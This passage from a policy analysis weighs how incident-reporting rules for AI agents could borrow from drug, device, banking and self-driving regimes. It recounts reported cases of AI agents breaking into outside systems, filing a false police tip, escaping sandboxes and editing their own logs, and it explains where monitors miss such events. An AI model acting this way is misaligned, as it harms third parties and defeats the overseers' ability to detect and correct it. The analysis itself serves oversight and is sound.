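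| Unanalyzed condition (nuclear power) | 8 hours, then a written report within 60 days | No report | Report of the faulty test setup, if significant |
| Fixed list (aviation) | Immediately | No report | Report if the list includes submissions to live systems |

### Could a system card be the baseline?

Anthropic's system cards, and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, could provide a baseline for judging which AI behavior is unexpected, as the investigator brochure does for a drug's effects. The developer would write its own baseline, but that alone does not rule out the approach, since drug sponsors write their own brochures. The greater danger is that the developer would write the baseline vaguely.

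*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the concerns about Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic uses "reckless" as shorthand for ignoring "commonsensical or explicitly stated safety constraints". If that description counted as a baseline entry for Anthropic's later models, the company could say that nearly everything it disclosed in 2026, including the visa applications, was expected.

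The drug rule's standard would prevent this. Under it, a general entry for recklessness would not cover filing forms on a government website, just as a general entry for strokes does not cover a particular kind of stroke. The standard also treats an event as unexpected if it is more severe than the one listed. Anthropic considered its cybersecurity incidents "more serious instances" than the behavior in its earlier system cards, so they would count as unexpected.

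The standard would still be harder to apply to AI. Doctors broadly agree on how a type of stroke relates to strokes in general, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about types of misbehavior. If Anthropic listed "submitting a sensitive form on a real website", a regulator would have to decide whether that covered filing a false tax return.

When the baseline is a system card, which lists a model's faults, only a new fault is a departure. If the baseline were instead a behavior specification, in which a developer sets out how its model should act, known faults would also be departures, however often the developer had reported them. The developer could then reduce the number of reportable events by promising less, but not by admitting more faults. Device makers have a similar incentive, since UTMB's definition of a malfunction includes a failure to meet claims in the device's labeling.

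A behavior that a system card does not mention is unexpected and may be reportable, but if a list of prohibitions does not mention it, the developer can argue that the agent broke no rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so, read literally, they prohibited the false tip only if it counted as destructive.

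A system card is therefore the better starting point, if the law limits what can go into the baseline. An entry should count only if the developer has observed the behavior in that model and already reported it, including its severity and frequency. The version in force on the day of the event should apply, so the developer cannot add an entry afterward. The most severe events should be reportable even if the baseline lists them, because an authority may need to respond as quickly to an expected break-in as to an unexpected one.

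### Where AI differs

Products in these industries have fairly specific purposes. An infusion pump delivers fluids to patients, so its manufacturer can judge what would happen if a malfunction recurred. A general-purpose AI model may write a poem for one user and manage a company's servers for another. Almost any error it makes could be disastrous in some setting, though most would be harmless in nearly all others. A recurrence test for AI would therefore need to specify the setting, for example by considering only settings where people already use the model with similar tools and permissions.

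AI developers also replace their products often. The four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed involved four different models. Under the drug rule, a reaction to a related drug does not make the same reaction expected in a new one, so an AI baseline built the same way would start again with each model. Developers would have to report old faults repeatedly, but the first recurrence in a new model would be useful to know about because it would show that an earlier fix had not worked or had not carried over. Borrowing the phrase "similar device" from the device rule could also help, by making developers consider what a malfunction in one model implies for others they have released.

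A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, which makes it hard to count events. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it would make little sense to file hundreds of reports. The copies are also less independent than patients in a trial, since a flaw in one is probably present in all. Nuclear regulation offers a useful precedent. A plant's owner must file a written report if a single cause could have disabled safety equipment in different systems, because backups offer little protection when they can all fail for the same reason. An AI monitor can also fail for the same reason as the model it checks, as happened when one accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning.

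The drug rule's trigger for an increased rate would be the hardest to transfer to AI, because there is no agreed way to measure a model's failure rate. Dividing Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents by the 481 million transcripts it scanned gives a rate of about one in 120 million. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was about 80%. These figures measure different things, and a developer could choose whichever made its model look safest.

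A law could require developers to publish the number of runs, the tools available to the agents and the safeguards in place, which would make event rates easier to compare over time. Until this information is available, a fixed list is easier to apply because a developer can recognize a listed event without knowing how often it normally happens.

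## How do AI companies notice such behavior, and when does the reporting clock start?

In 2026, listed events often went unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems in January, and the company found out in August. AI laws mostly count their deadlines from when a company learns of an event, so weak monitoring can delay a report by far longer than the legal deadline.

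### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, and slower ones examine whatever the fast filters flag more closely. Other monitors periodically check stored logs for failures that the real-time checks missed.

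Tests had less of this protection than public products. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts (the records of what a model read, wrote and did) afterward. Sampling can easily miss rare events. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had searched. A random 10% sample would have had about an even chance of missing all six.

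Anthropic has since built a monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the agent's command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such an alert would give a reporting deadline a definite starting time.

But people have to take alerts seriously. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert, and two weeks later the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Sidhu and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because a more sensitive monitor produces more alerts for people to check.

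The new monitor might not catch every uninstructed action either. An agent allowed to browse live websites can submit a false form without escaping from anything. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Searches of old logs

Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents by searching stored transcripts, but the first search missed one. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had AI agents look for the relevant transcripts to save time, and they overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR.

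The second search first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. This method is thorough at finding internet access, but it relies on a model to judge what the agent did with that access, and the model can repeat the agent's mistakes.

Besides transcripts, companies can check network logs, which list the connections a computer makes. These logs can show that a supposedly sealed machine has reached the internet even if nobody reads the model's reasoning. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether the company or Irregular had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office also asked whether anyone had seen unusual activity before July 23, a question Anthropic had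 not answered in its reply to an earlier letter. If someone had, the date of discovery would be earlier than the one Anthropic gave.

In July, Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also said neither had known about the open internet connection until that month.

### Reports from people

Automated monitors miss a substantial share of incidents, even in commercial services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of the production incidents it analyzed in generative AI cloud services.

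The figure is only a rough guide to how often monitors miss uninstructed behavior. It concerns services already in use, while most of the confirmed cases of 2026 arose in tests. Incidents in a cloud service can include ordinary outages, which are probably easier for a monitor to recognize than an agent's bad decision. The people who reported the incidents may have included the provider's engineers as well as customers. The study also could not count incidents that nobody noticed, so monitors may have missed more than 38.3%.

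Outsiders were important in several of the 2026 cases, including the Hugging Face breach and the incident in AISI's tests. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

An outsider who notices something strange also needs somewhere to report it. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a program for reporting flaws in the company's products, accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by its agents if they show "plausible and material harm". For prompt injections, the attack must work at least half the time. These conditions suit a security researcher who can repeat an experiment, but would not have suited the moderator of the German wiki, who had to clean up the mess but could not reproduce it or tell whose agents had made it.

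### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

California's reporting duty applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI if they have trained a model above the law's computing threshold. A company's own policy therefore matters most for events the law doesn't cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have published commitments relevant to such events.

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki case, it said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behavior, The Next Web reports. Its claim that none existed was only partly true. The EU code of practice already set rules for serious incidents, although the wiki case did not fit them well. OpenAI also had an internal policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, which requires managers to "promptly escalate issues" and protects employees who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation.

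The industry had no agreed rule on when to tell the public about misbehavior that no law required companies to report. An internal escalation rule cannot fill that gap. It also depends on managers recognizing a concern, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do with the agents' messages.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the legal side, has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident, and that response teams then assess its cause, scope and impact. The framework also sorts risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control into tiers. These tiers rate the danger a model poses rather than the severity of a particular event, so a model in a high tier can still have a trivial accident.

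On September 16, OpenAI published the standard it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behavior. It came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for employees to report safety issues internally.

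AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) gives examples that include new ways for models to act without authorization or coordinate with one another. Neither example requires harm, so the framework could cover the wiki case. But if the behavior has to be new, a developer could leave out repeats, which would hide a recurring fault. Reporting also depends on a finding of misalignment, which a company may later reverse, as Anthropic did.

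Anthropic publishes much of its information on a schedule, in system cards for new models and in regular risk reports. In October, it said it was trying to publish standalone reports on model behavior more often. A schedule ensures that some information comes out even if no single event seems important enough to report, but it can leave an affected organization waiting for that information.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
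|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incidents; separately, misaligned behavior under the voluntary framework | Scheduled reports, with standalone reports on behavior the company considers important |
| Severity | Response teams assess scope and impact; risk tiers apply to models | In October, a comparison with the company's earlier incidents |
| Internal escalation | Monitors, employees and users can flag an event; managers must escalate concerns | In tests, a monitor blocks the action and alerts a person |
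| Outside recipient | Authorities in the EU and California where the law requires it; the public | The public; in October, also the White House and affected agencies |

Anthropic has also set conditions for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. They must state what each exercise allows and continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of bounds, they must stop it, and the monitor must alert a person. Boundaries should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the model finds that it does have access, which would make later disputes about an agent's limits easier to settle.

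### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false homicide tip shows how long an event can go unnoticed even when both the company and the affected organization have a record of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip referred to a description of the perpetrator, but Bot Mutiny notes that the page gave none.

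Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. It told the police on October 7 and the public on October 9. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Most of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to police passed before the discovery. Anthropic then took nine days to pass on what it had found. A strict deadline counted from discovery could have saved about a week, while better monitoring could have saved more than two months. Anthropic was faster in July, when it took three days after identifying the incidents to begin notifying the organizations its models had broken into.

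The discovery also came 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. That search may not have included this run, or the tip may not have seemed serious enough to stand out among cases of hacking. Either way, a company can search carefully for one kind of misbehavior and still miss another.

The police could not have reported the incident themselves. They found the submission in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the submission as spam, and it never reached investigators. Nothing in the text would have shown a detective that an AI agent had written it.

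### Four ways to start the clock

Hoefer points out that the Philadelphia case involves at least three clocks. A law could count its deadline from when the event occurred, or from when the company discovered it, had reasonable grounds to believe it was reportable, or confirmed its cause. The table applies each starting point to the false tip, using the deadlines in New York's law (72 hours), the Moran bill (seven days) and California's law (15 days). The exercise is hypothetical because none of the three would probably require a report of the tip.

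| Clock starts at | Starting date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 7 days | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | July 18 | July 21 | July 25 | August 2 |
| Discovery | September 28 | October 1 | October 5 | October 13 |
| Reasonable belief | Between September 28 and October 7 | Between October 1 and 10 | Between October 5 and 14 | Between October 13 and 22 |
| Confirmed cause | October 9, if Anthropic's published account is enough | October 12 | October 16 | October 24 |

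If the October 7 notice to police had been the required report, it would have been late under every deadline that runs from the occurrence. If the deadlines ran from discovery, it would have missed the two shorter ones but met California's. If they ran from a confirmed cause, it would have been early.

The date of **occurrence** is the easiest to establish afterward, because computer systems record it. But if the clock started then, all three deadlines would have passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A law can reasonably penalize poor monitoring, but it makes more sense to do so directly than to impose a deadline the company could not have met.

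Starting the clock at **discovery** avoids this problem, but discovery needs a definition. Anthropic found the first signs of its cybersecurity incidents on July 23 and identified three break-ins the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 26 or July 27, depending on which date counted as discovery. A law also has to specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer at an outside testing firm may see the evidence weeks before anyone at the developer does, and an automated monitor may flag an event before any person reads the alert.

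**Reasonable belief** allows for some checking before the clock starts. Anthropic's staff probably had grounds to believe the tip was real as soon as they read the transcript on September 28. A more cautious company might first confirm that the website was live and the form had gone through. In this case, the police could do that only after October 7. The table gives a range to reflect this difference. New York's first bill would have narrowed the range by starting the clock when the developer learned the facts, rather than when its staff drew a conclusion.

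Starting the clock at a **confirmed cause** is the least workable option. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior it disclosed in October to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That doesn't obviously fit the tip, since the instructions had not ruled out submitting forms, and it doesn't explain why the model invented a sighting. If a regulator had required the company to explain the invented sighting before the clock started, it might never have started.

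Discovery is the best of the four starting points for a first-notice deadline, if the law defines it as the moment an employee, contractor or monitor first identified the relevant facts. The report should also give the dates when the event occurred and when the company notified anyone affected. An authority could then see whether the company was slow to detect the event or slow to report it.

### Who can see what the agent did

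When a developer runs its own agent on its own computers, it can keep every relevant record: the instructions, what the agent read and did, and the network traffic. In any other arrangement, several parties each hold part of this evidence.

If a customer runs an agent through a developer's online service, the developer processes the text going into and out of the model. The developer can see a command to delete a folder, but may not know whether the customer's rules allowed the deletion or whether the folder held anything important. The customer knows the rules and can see the damage. The owner of an outside website that the agent uses sees only the agent's requests to that site, and may not realize they come from an AI agent.

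Each part of the definition of an uninstructed action depends on different evidence. The developer may be the first to notice that an agent's actions look strange, but only the customer can say that they were unauthorized. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that "no single actor has visibility into all potential indicators of harm", and note that cloud providers, partner companies and businesses that build on a model may each hold some of the signals. A reporting duty that applies only to developers would need a matching duty on customers to pass on what they know, as the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to do.

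Uninstructed behavior is even harder for developers to notice in models with public weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately, and no record goes back to the developer. The person who set the agent's task may have the only logs, or may have kept none. If the agent filed a false police tip, even a diligent search of the developer's own records would not reveal it. The developer would learn of it only from the operator, the police or somebody else who had traced the model.

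A reporting rule for such models would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the agent. That is practical for a bank or a hospital, which can keep logs and already answers to regulators, but much less so for a private individual, who may not know the rule exists. Outsiders would remain the main source of information about those cases, and they would have the same difficulty tracing an agent as the researchers who studied the wiki posts.

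### The records a reporting duty requires

A company cannot report that an action was uninstructed unless it has kept the instructions. To rule out a prompt injection, it also needs a record of everything the agent read before acting. To show that the action broke a limit, it needs a record of the agent's permissions and any changes to them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping organizational records too, such as the safeguards in place and who approved exceptions to them, because the cause may be a manager's decision rather than the model's behavior.

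The company also has to keep these records long enough to find incidents in them. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it would have had no record of the Philadelphia tip when it discovered the incident. To still have a record of the January break-in, it would have had to keep transcripts for about seven months. If a law sets a reporting deadline of a few days but no minimum period for keeping logs, a company could easily comply by accident because it had deleted the relevant logs before anyone noticed the incident.

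Keeping every record puts privacy at risk, because users' conversations with an agent can contain medical or financial details. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough to protect people's identities. In systems of several agents, the existing ways of storing information also may not let an investigator trace which agent did what. As a compromise, companies could keep full records of tests, which contain little customer data, and keep records from ordinary use for a shorter time unless a monitor or a complaint flags them.

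### What the federal guidance recommends

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, addresses many of these problems. It covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

One practice is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. Hoefer says this involves preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analyzing the root cause and writing a report afterward. Tamper resistance is important when an agent under investigation can edit its own logs, as OpenAI's agents edited theirs in the Hugging Face case.

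Two other practices are for organizations to validate and secure their monitors, and to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The agencies also recommend that organizations prepare before an incident by running drills that include reporting and creating channels through which outsiders can report control incidents. Such a channel could have helped the German moderator if he had known which company to contact. Outsiders often do not know this, so a shared channel run by a public body might work better than a separate one at each developer.

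Three further practices deal with reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. Anthropic did all three with the Philadelphia tip, a week before the guidance came out.

These audiences need different information at different times. The police needed the date and text of the tip quickly so they could find it and make sure nobody acted on it. A federal agency can make more use of the model's name, its instructions and any similar cases. The public can wait for a fuller account that does not expose weaknesses in someone else's website. A binding rule could set the shortest deadline for notifying affected parties, because they are often the only ones who can limit the damage to their own systems.

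## What goes wrong when the threshold is too low or too high?

If the reporting threshold is too low, people spend time writing and reading uninformative reports, which bury the important ones (over-reporting). If it is too high, the people who could act on important events never hear about them (under-reporting). Medicine has both problems. FDA officials judged 86% of a sample of urgent drug-trial reports to be of little use, yet most side effects in patients outside trials go unreported. Nobody has measured either problem well for AI, but there is some evidence from banks, hospitals, cars and aircraft about what leads people to over-report or under-report.

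### Weighing a report's cost against its value

A report is worth filing if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the event matters, *V* is the value of an early warning if it does, and *C* is the cost of writing and reading the report. Dividing *C* by *V* gives the lowest chance at which a report pays for itself. Suppose a report takes $2,500 of staff time in total. If an early warning would be worth $250,000, a 1% chance is enough. If it would be worth $250 million, one chance in 100,000 is enough. A rule can therefore demand much less evidence for a possible attack on a power grid than for a possible unwanted purchase.

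The value of a warning depends on what people can still prevent, not on how bad the event was. The first report of a new kind of behavior may be very useful even if nobody was hurt, while a tenth report of a serious fault may add little if the authority already understands it.

The formula also leaves out how the burdens and benefits of reporting are divided. The company has to prepare the report and face any lawsuit or embarrassment that follows, while much of the benefit goes to other developers and possible victims. Without outside pressure, the company will probably file too few reports. A penalty for failing to report can correct this, but it can also lead the company to file too many.

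Moving the reporting threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, describe this trade-off for banks that report suspected money laundering. They model the evidence about innocent and guilty transactions as two overlapping bell curves, and the bank reports any transaction whose evidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more crimes. Only better evidence, which reduces the overlap between the curves, reduces both errors. For AI agents, a missed break-in can do far more harm than an hour wasted reading reports, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But harmless events probably far outnumber serious ones, which is a reason to set it higher.

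### How the meaning of "significant" multiplies the reports

The federal guidance on control incidents doesn't define "significant", and a hypothetical example shows why the definition matters. Suppose developers carry out a million agent runs a day, and in one of every 5,000 an agent tries to act on a system outside its task. For ten of those 200 daily attempts, an early warning would help someone prevent harm. The authority's staff can read 60 reports a day and can't tell in advance which ones are important.

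| An act is "significant" if the agent... | Reports a day | Reports that matter | Reports read | Important reports read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| damaged an outside system | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| reached an outside system | 50 | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| tried to reach an outside system | 200 | 10 | 60 | 3 |

The narrowest and broadest definitions do equally badly. The narrowest leaves seven of the ten important events unreported. All ten are reported under the broadest, but the staff read only three of those reports on an average day.

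A small change in wording, from "reached" to "tried to reach", quadruples the number of reports. Only one of the 150 extra reports matters, or about 0.7%, which is below the 1% needed to justify a $2,500 report when a warning is worth $250,000. Moving from "damaged" to "reached" adds 46 reports, six of which matter, so they are well worth their cost.

A threshold that works now may not work for long. If developers doubled the number of runs and nothing else changed, the middle definition would produce 100 reports a day, and the staff would read about 11 of the 20 important ones. The authority could hire more people or use AI models to sort the reports. Sorting would help most with the broadest definition, but a model might also filter out important reports.

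### The tens of thousands of episodes

There is some evidence for the volume problem. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and neither company stated it publicly in the article. It covers successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, in internal testing and in the real world. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm.

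The total also includes behavior that testers were trying to provoke. Mills cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. Those tests set tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. Developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many attempts. "Tens of thousands" is therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, though it better indicates how many reports an authority might receive if a law covered every attempt and did not exempt tests. At 60 reports a day, the staff in the example would need 11 months to read 20,000.

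OpenAI's voluntary framework, published ten days earlier, came with only six reports. Those six are published reports, while the tens of thousands are episodes under investigation at two companies, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything. But somebody had to decide which episodes to publish, and outsiders cannot check those decisions.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI prioritizes cases with the most severe effects on third parties, and also examines lesser abuse such as spam. That order makes sense for warning victims. It is less suited to finding early signs of lost control, because an agent that takes over one of its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did, may not affect any third party.

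Governments also have not settled when a national authority should report a detected incident to other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* found no operational criteria for that decision.

### Drug trials: many urgent reports, little information

The FDA's cancer and blood disease office alone received an average of 17,686 urgent drug-trial reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day, according to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016).

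FDA officials then examined a random sample of 160 reports from 2015. More than half described reactions that the company's own documents already listed. Only 38 met all three legal criteria (a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused), and the officials considered 16 of those to be anticipated anyway. The remaining 22 useful reports made up about 14% of the sample. At that rate, the office's staff would have had to read more than 17,000 reports a year to find about 2,400 useful ones.

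The rule's wording was only part of the problem. To reduce uninformative reports, the FDA clarified in 2010 how companies should judge causation, but the number went up slightly. The officials blamed conflicting rules in different countries, unclear thresholds for reporting groups of events together, and fear of liability. Sending in a doubtful report wastes some of the FDA's time, but a company could face a lawsuit if it withholds one and a patient later dies.

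AI developers could soon be in the same position. They already face different definitions and deadlines in Europe and several US states. A cautious lawyer might advise filing under the broadest definition everywhere, and a clearer definition in one state would not change that advice.

### How heavier fines can make reports less useful

The most detailed theory of over-reporting concerns banks. The US government fines banks that fail to report transactions it later prosecutes as money laundering, but it does not fine them for reporting innocent customers. Takáts (2006) modeled the effects of this imbalance in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

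In the model, the bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a usually correct signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether a report exists, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. The government then decides how hard to investigate.

Suppose, with fictional numbers, that 1% of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only transactions with a high signal, about 8% of those are laundering, compared with 0.1% of the rest, so investigators can use the reports to decide where to look. If the bank reports every transaction, 1% of the reported transactions are laundering, which is the rate investigators already knew, so the reports don't narrow their search.

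The bank's choice depends on the size of the fine. Suppose monitoring costs $50 per transaction, filing a report costs $100, and investigators uncover a tenth of the laundering that nobody reports:

- With a fine below about $68,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all and occasionally paying the fine.
- With a fine between about $68,000 and $892,000, it monitors and reports only suspicious transactions.
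- With a fine above about $892,000, it reports everything, because even a 0.1% chance of laundering is too expensive to ignore.

In the full model, investigators also adjust their effort, but the pattern is the same. Moderate fines increase prosecutions, but excessive fines push them back down to the level expected when banks monitor nothing, and everyone also pays for the paperwork. Takáts also concludes, less obviously, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more harmful crimes harder and a bank that doesn't report therefore already runs a greater risk of a penalty.

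US data from the time fit the theory. Fines by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends don't prove that fines made the reports less informative, since prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the September 11 attacks. But the agency complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing defensively, whether or not a transaction was suspicious.

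Evidence from Italy is more mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected and uninspected banks before and after the inspections. When an inspection led to action against a bank, such as a reprimand or a proposed fine, the bank filed more reports, including more high-quality ones. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, just after it began to rely more on banks' own judgment, and concluded that false alarms had probably increased while missed cases fell. They had to infer the fall from their model because undetected laundering can't be counted.

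The two Italian studies measured different changes in different years, so both could be right. Gara and colleagues' result challenges a simple version of the theory more strongly because it rests on a direct comparison between banks. It suggests that some enforcement can increase both the number and the quality of reports, which is consistent with Takáts's model as long as the penalties stay in the middle range.

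The theory assumes that a report carries little information, and how far it applies to AI depends mostly on whether that is true. A developer can attach the agent's transcript, its instructions and a severity rating. An authority that received all three could distinguish a serious report from a defensive one, so extra reports would do less damage. California asks only for a date and a short statement, so its form is closer to the bank's.

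Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would be hard to justify for AI because it would discourage companies from sharing near misses, which they are already reluctant to do. There are also few frontier developers, so an authority could instead tell a company that its reports were useless and ask for better ones.

### How much goes unreported

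Drug side effects are the best-studied case of under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that identified side effects independently, such as by monitoring hospitals and general practices, and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The studies gave 43 estimates of the share that went unreported, as *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes. The median was 94%, and the middle half ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

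Severity does little to prevent underreporting. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare and often fatal reaction in which sheets of skin detach, so a doctor can hardly overlook it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% of which were reported to the national program.

Hospitals do better at recording harm internally, but they still miss about half of it. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018. The hospitals had failed to capture 49% of those events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A 2012 study put the figure at 86%. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient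 Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

Those misses are threshold failures, since the staff had their own idea of what counted, and they happened before anyone outside the hospital was involved. HHS OIG's companion report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals told the federal Medicare agency and state authorities about few of the events they did capture.

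Under-reporting can be avoided. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. It probably helps that bird strikes are easy to recognize and rarely the pilot's fault, advantages that uninstructed actions by AI agents lack.

Nobody can calculate a similar percentage for AI agents, because nobody knows the true number of events. Public databases don't help much. Atherton, who works on the AI Incident Database, told Time that its news-based records are "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rise in reported incidents can mean that the systems have become more dangerous, that people are using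 them more, or that people have become more likely to notice and report problems.

The hospital study suggests a way around this. Outside reviewers could read a random sample of a developer's transcripts, identify reportable events independently, and check how many of them the developer had found. The sample would have to be large because serious events are rare, and the reviewers would need access that developers have so far granted only occasionally.

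### Why people and companies stay silent

In surveys, medical staff attribute failures to report more often to missing forms or a lack of training than to fear of punishment, the usual explanation. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* surveyed 210 pharmacists in Ghana. About 66% blamed a lack of reporting forms, half blamed ignorance of the procedure, and about a quarter each mentioned legal consequences and bad publicity for the pharmacy. In *Knowledge, attitude and practice of physicians and nurses*, a survey at a Ghanaian teaching hospital, four-fifths of respondents blamed a lack of training, and two-thirds rejected the idea that health workers stay silent to avoid legal trouble.

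People may not admit to fear in a survey, and a pharmacist in Accra is in a very different position from an AI company in San Francisco. Still, the results suggest that legal protection is not a complete solution. The moderator of the German wiki, for instance, had nowhere obvious to report what he saw.

Companies have stronger reasons to worry, because a report can start an investigation, supply evidence for a lawsuit or frighten customers and investors. Even a law that limits how the report can be used, as the Moran bill would, cannot stop newspapers from writing about the event. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts, for example, led to headlines about its models' behavior.

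Liability pushes drug companies to report too much, because they have to disclose side effects eventually and staying silent is riskier for them than reporting. It pushes other companies to report too little. An AI developer, for example, may be the only party that knows an event took place, so reporting it may be riskier than staying silent.

The worst incentive a reporting rule can create is to avoid looking for incidents. In Takáts's model, a bank that does not monitor has nothing to report, and when the fine is low, not monitoring is its cheapest choice. Reporting deadlines that run from discovery give AI developers a similar incentive. Larger penalties for late reports may strengthen it, because a developer that discovers an incident then risks a larger penalty. This is another reason to penalize poor monitoring directly.

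### What self-driving cars reveal about counting

Regulators have about a decade of experience with both kinds of trigger from self-driving cars. California required companies that tested the cars on public roads to file a yearly report of every "disengagement". A disengagement occurs when the technology fails, or when safe operation requires the human test driver to take over immediately. This trigger is behavior-based because companies had to report disengagements even when no crash happened.

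It was hard to decide when safety had required the driver to take over. Apple told the state that it had at first logged every takeover and then, from July 2018, counted only "important" ones. Its reported rate fell from roughly one disengagement per mile to about one per 2,000 miles, largely because of this change in counting. Waymo, which used its own judgment about which takeovers mattered, reported one per 11,000 miles in the same year. News outlets ranked the companies by these figures even though the companies had counted takeovers differently.

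Other choices also affected the totals. A company could improve its figures by testing on quiet suburban roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, though waiting longer would make the test more dangerous. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for several years because it classed its system as driver assistance, which the rule did not cover. An AI law that required developers to count "significant" actions and made the totals public would encourage similar choices.

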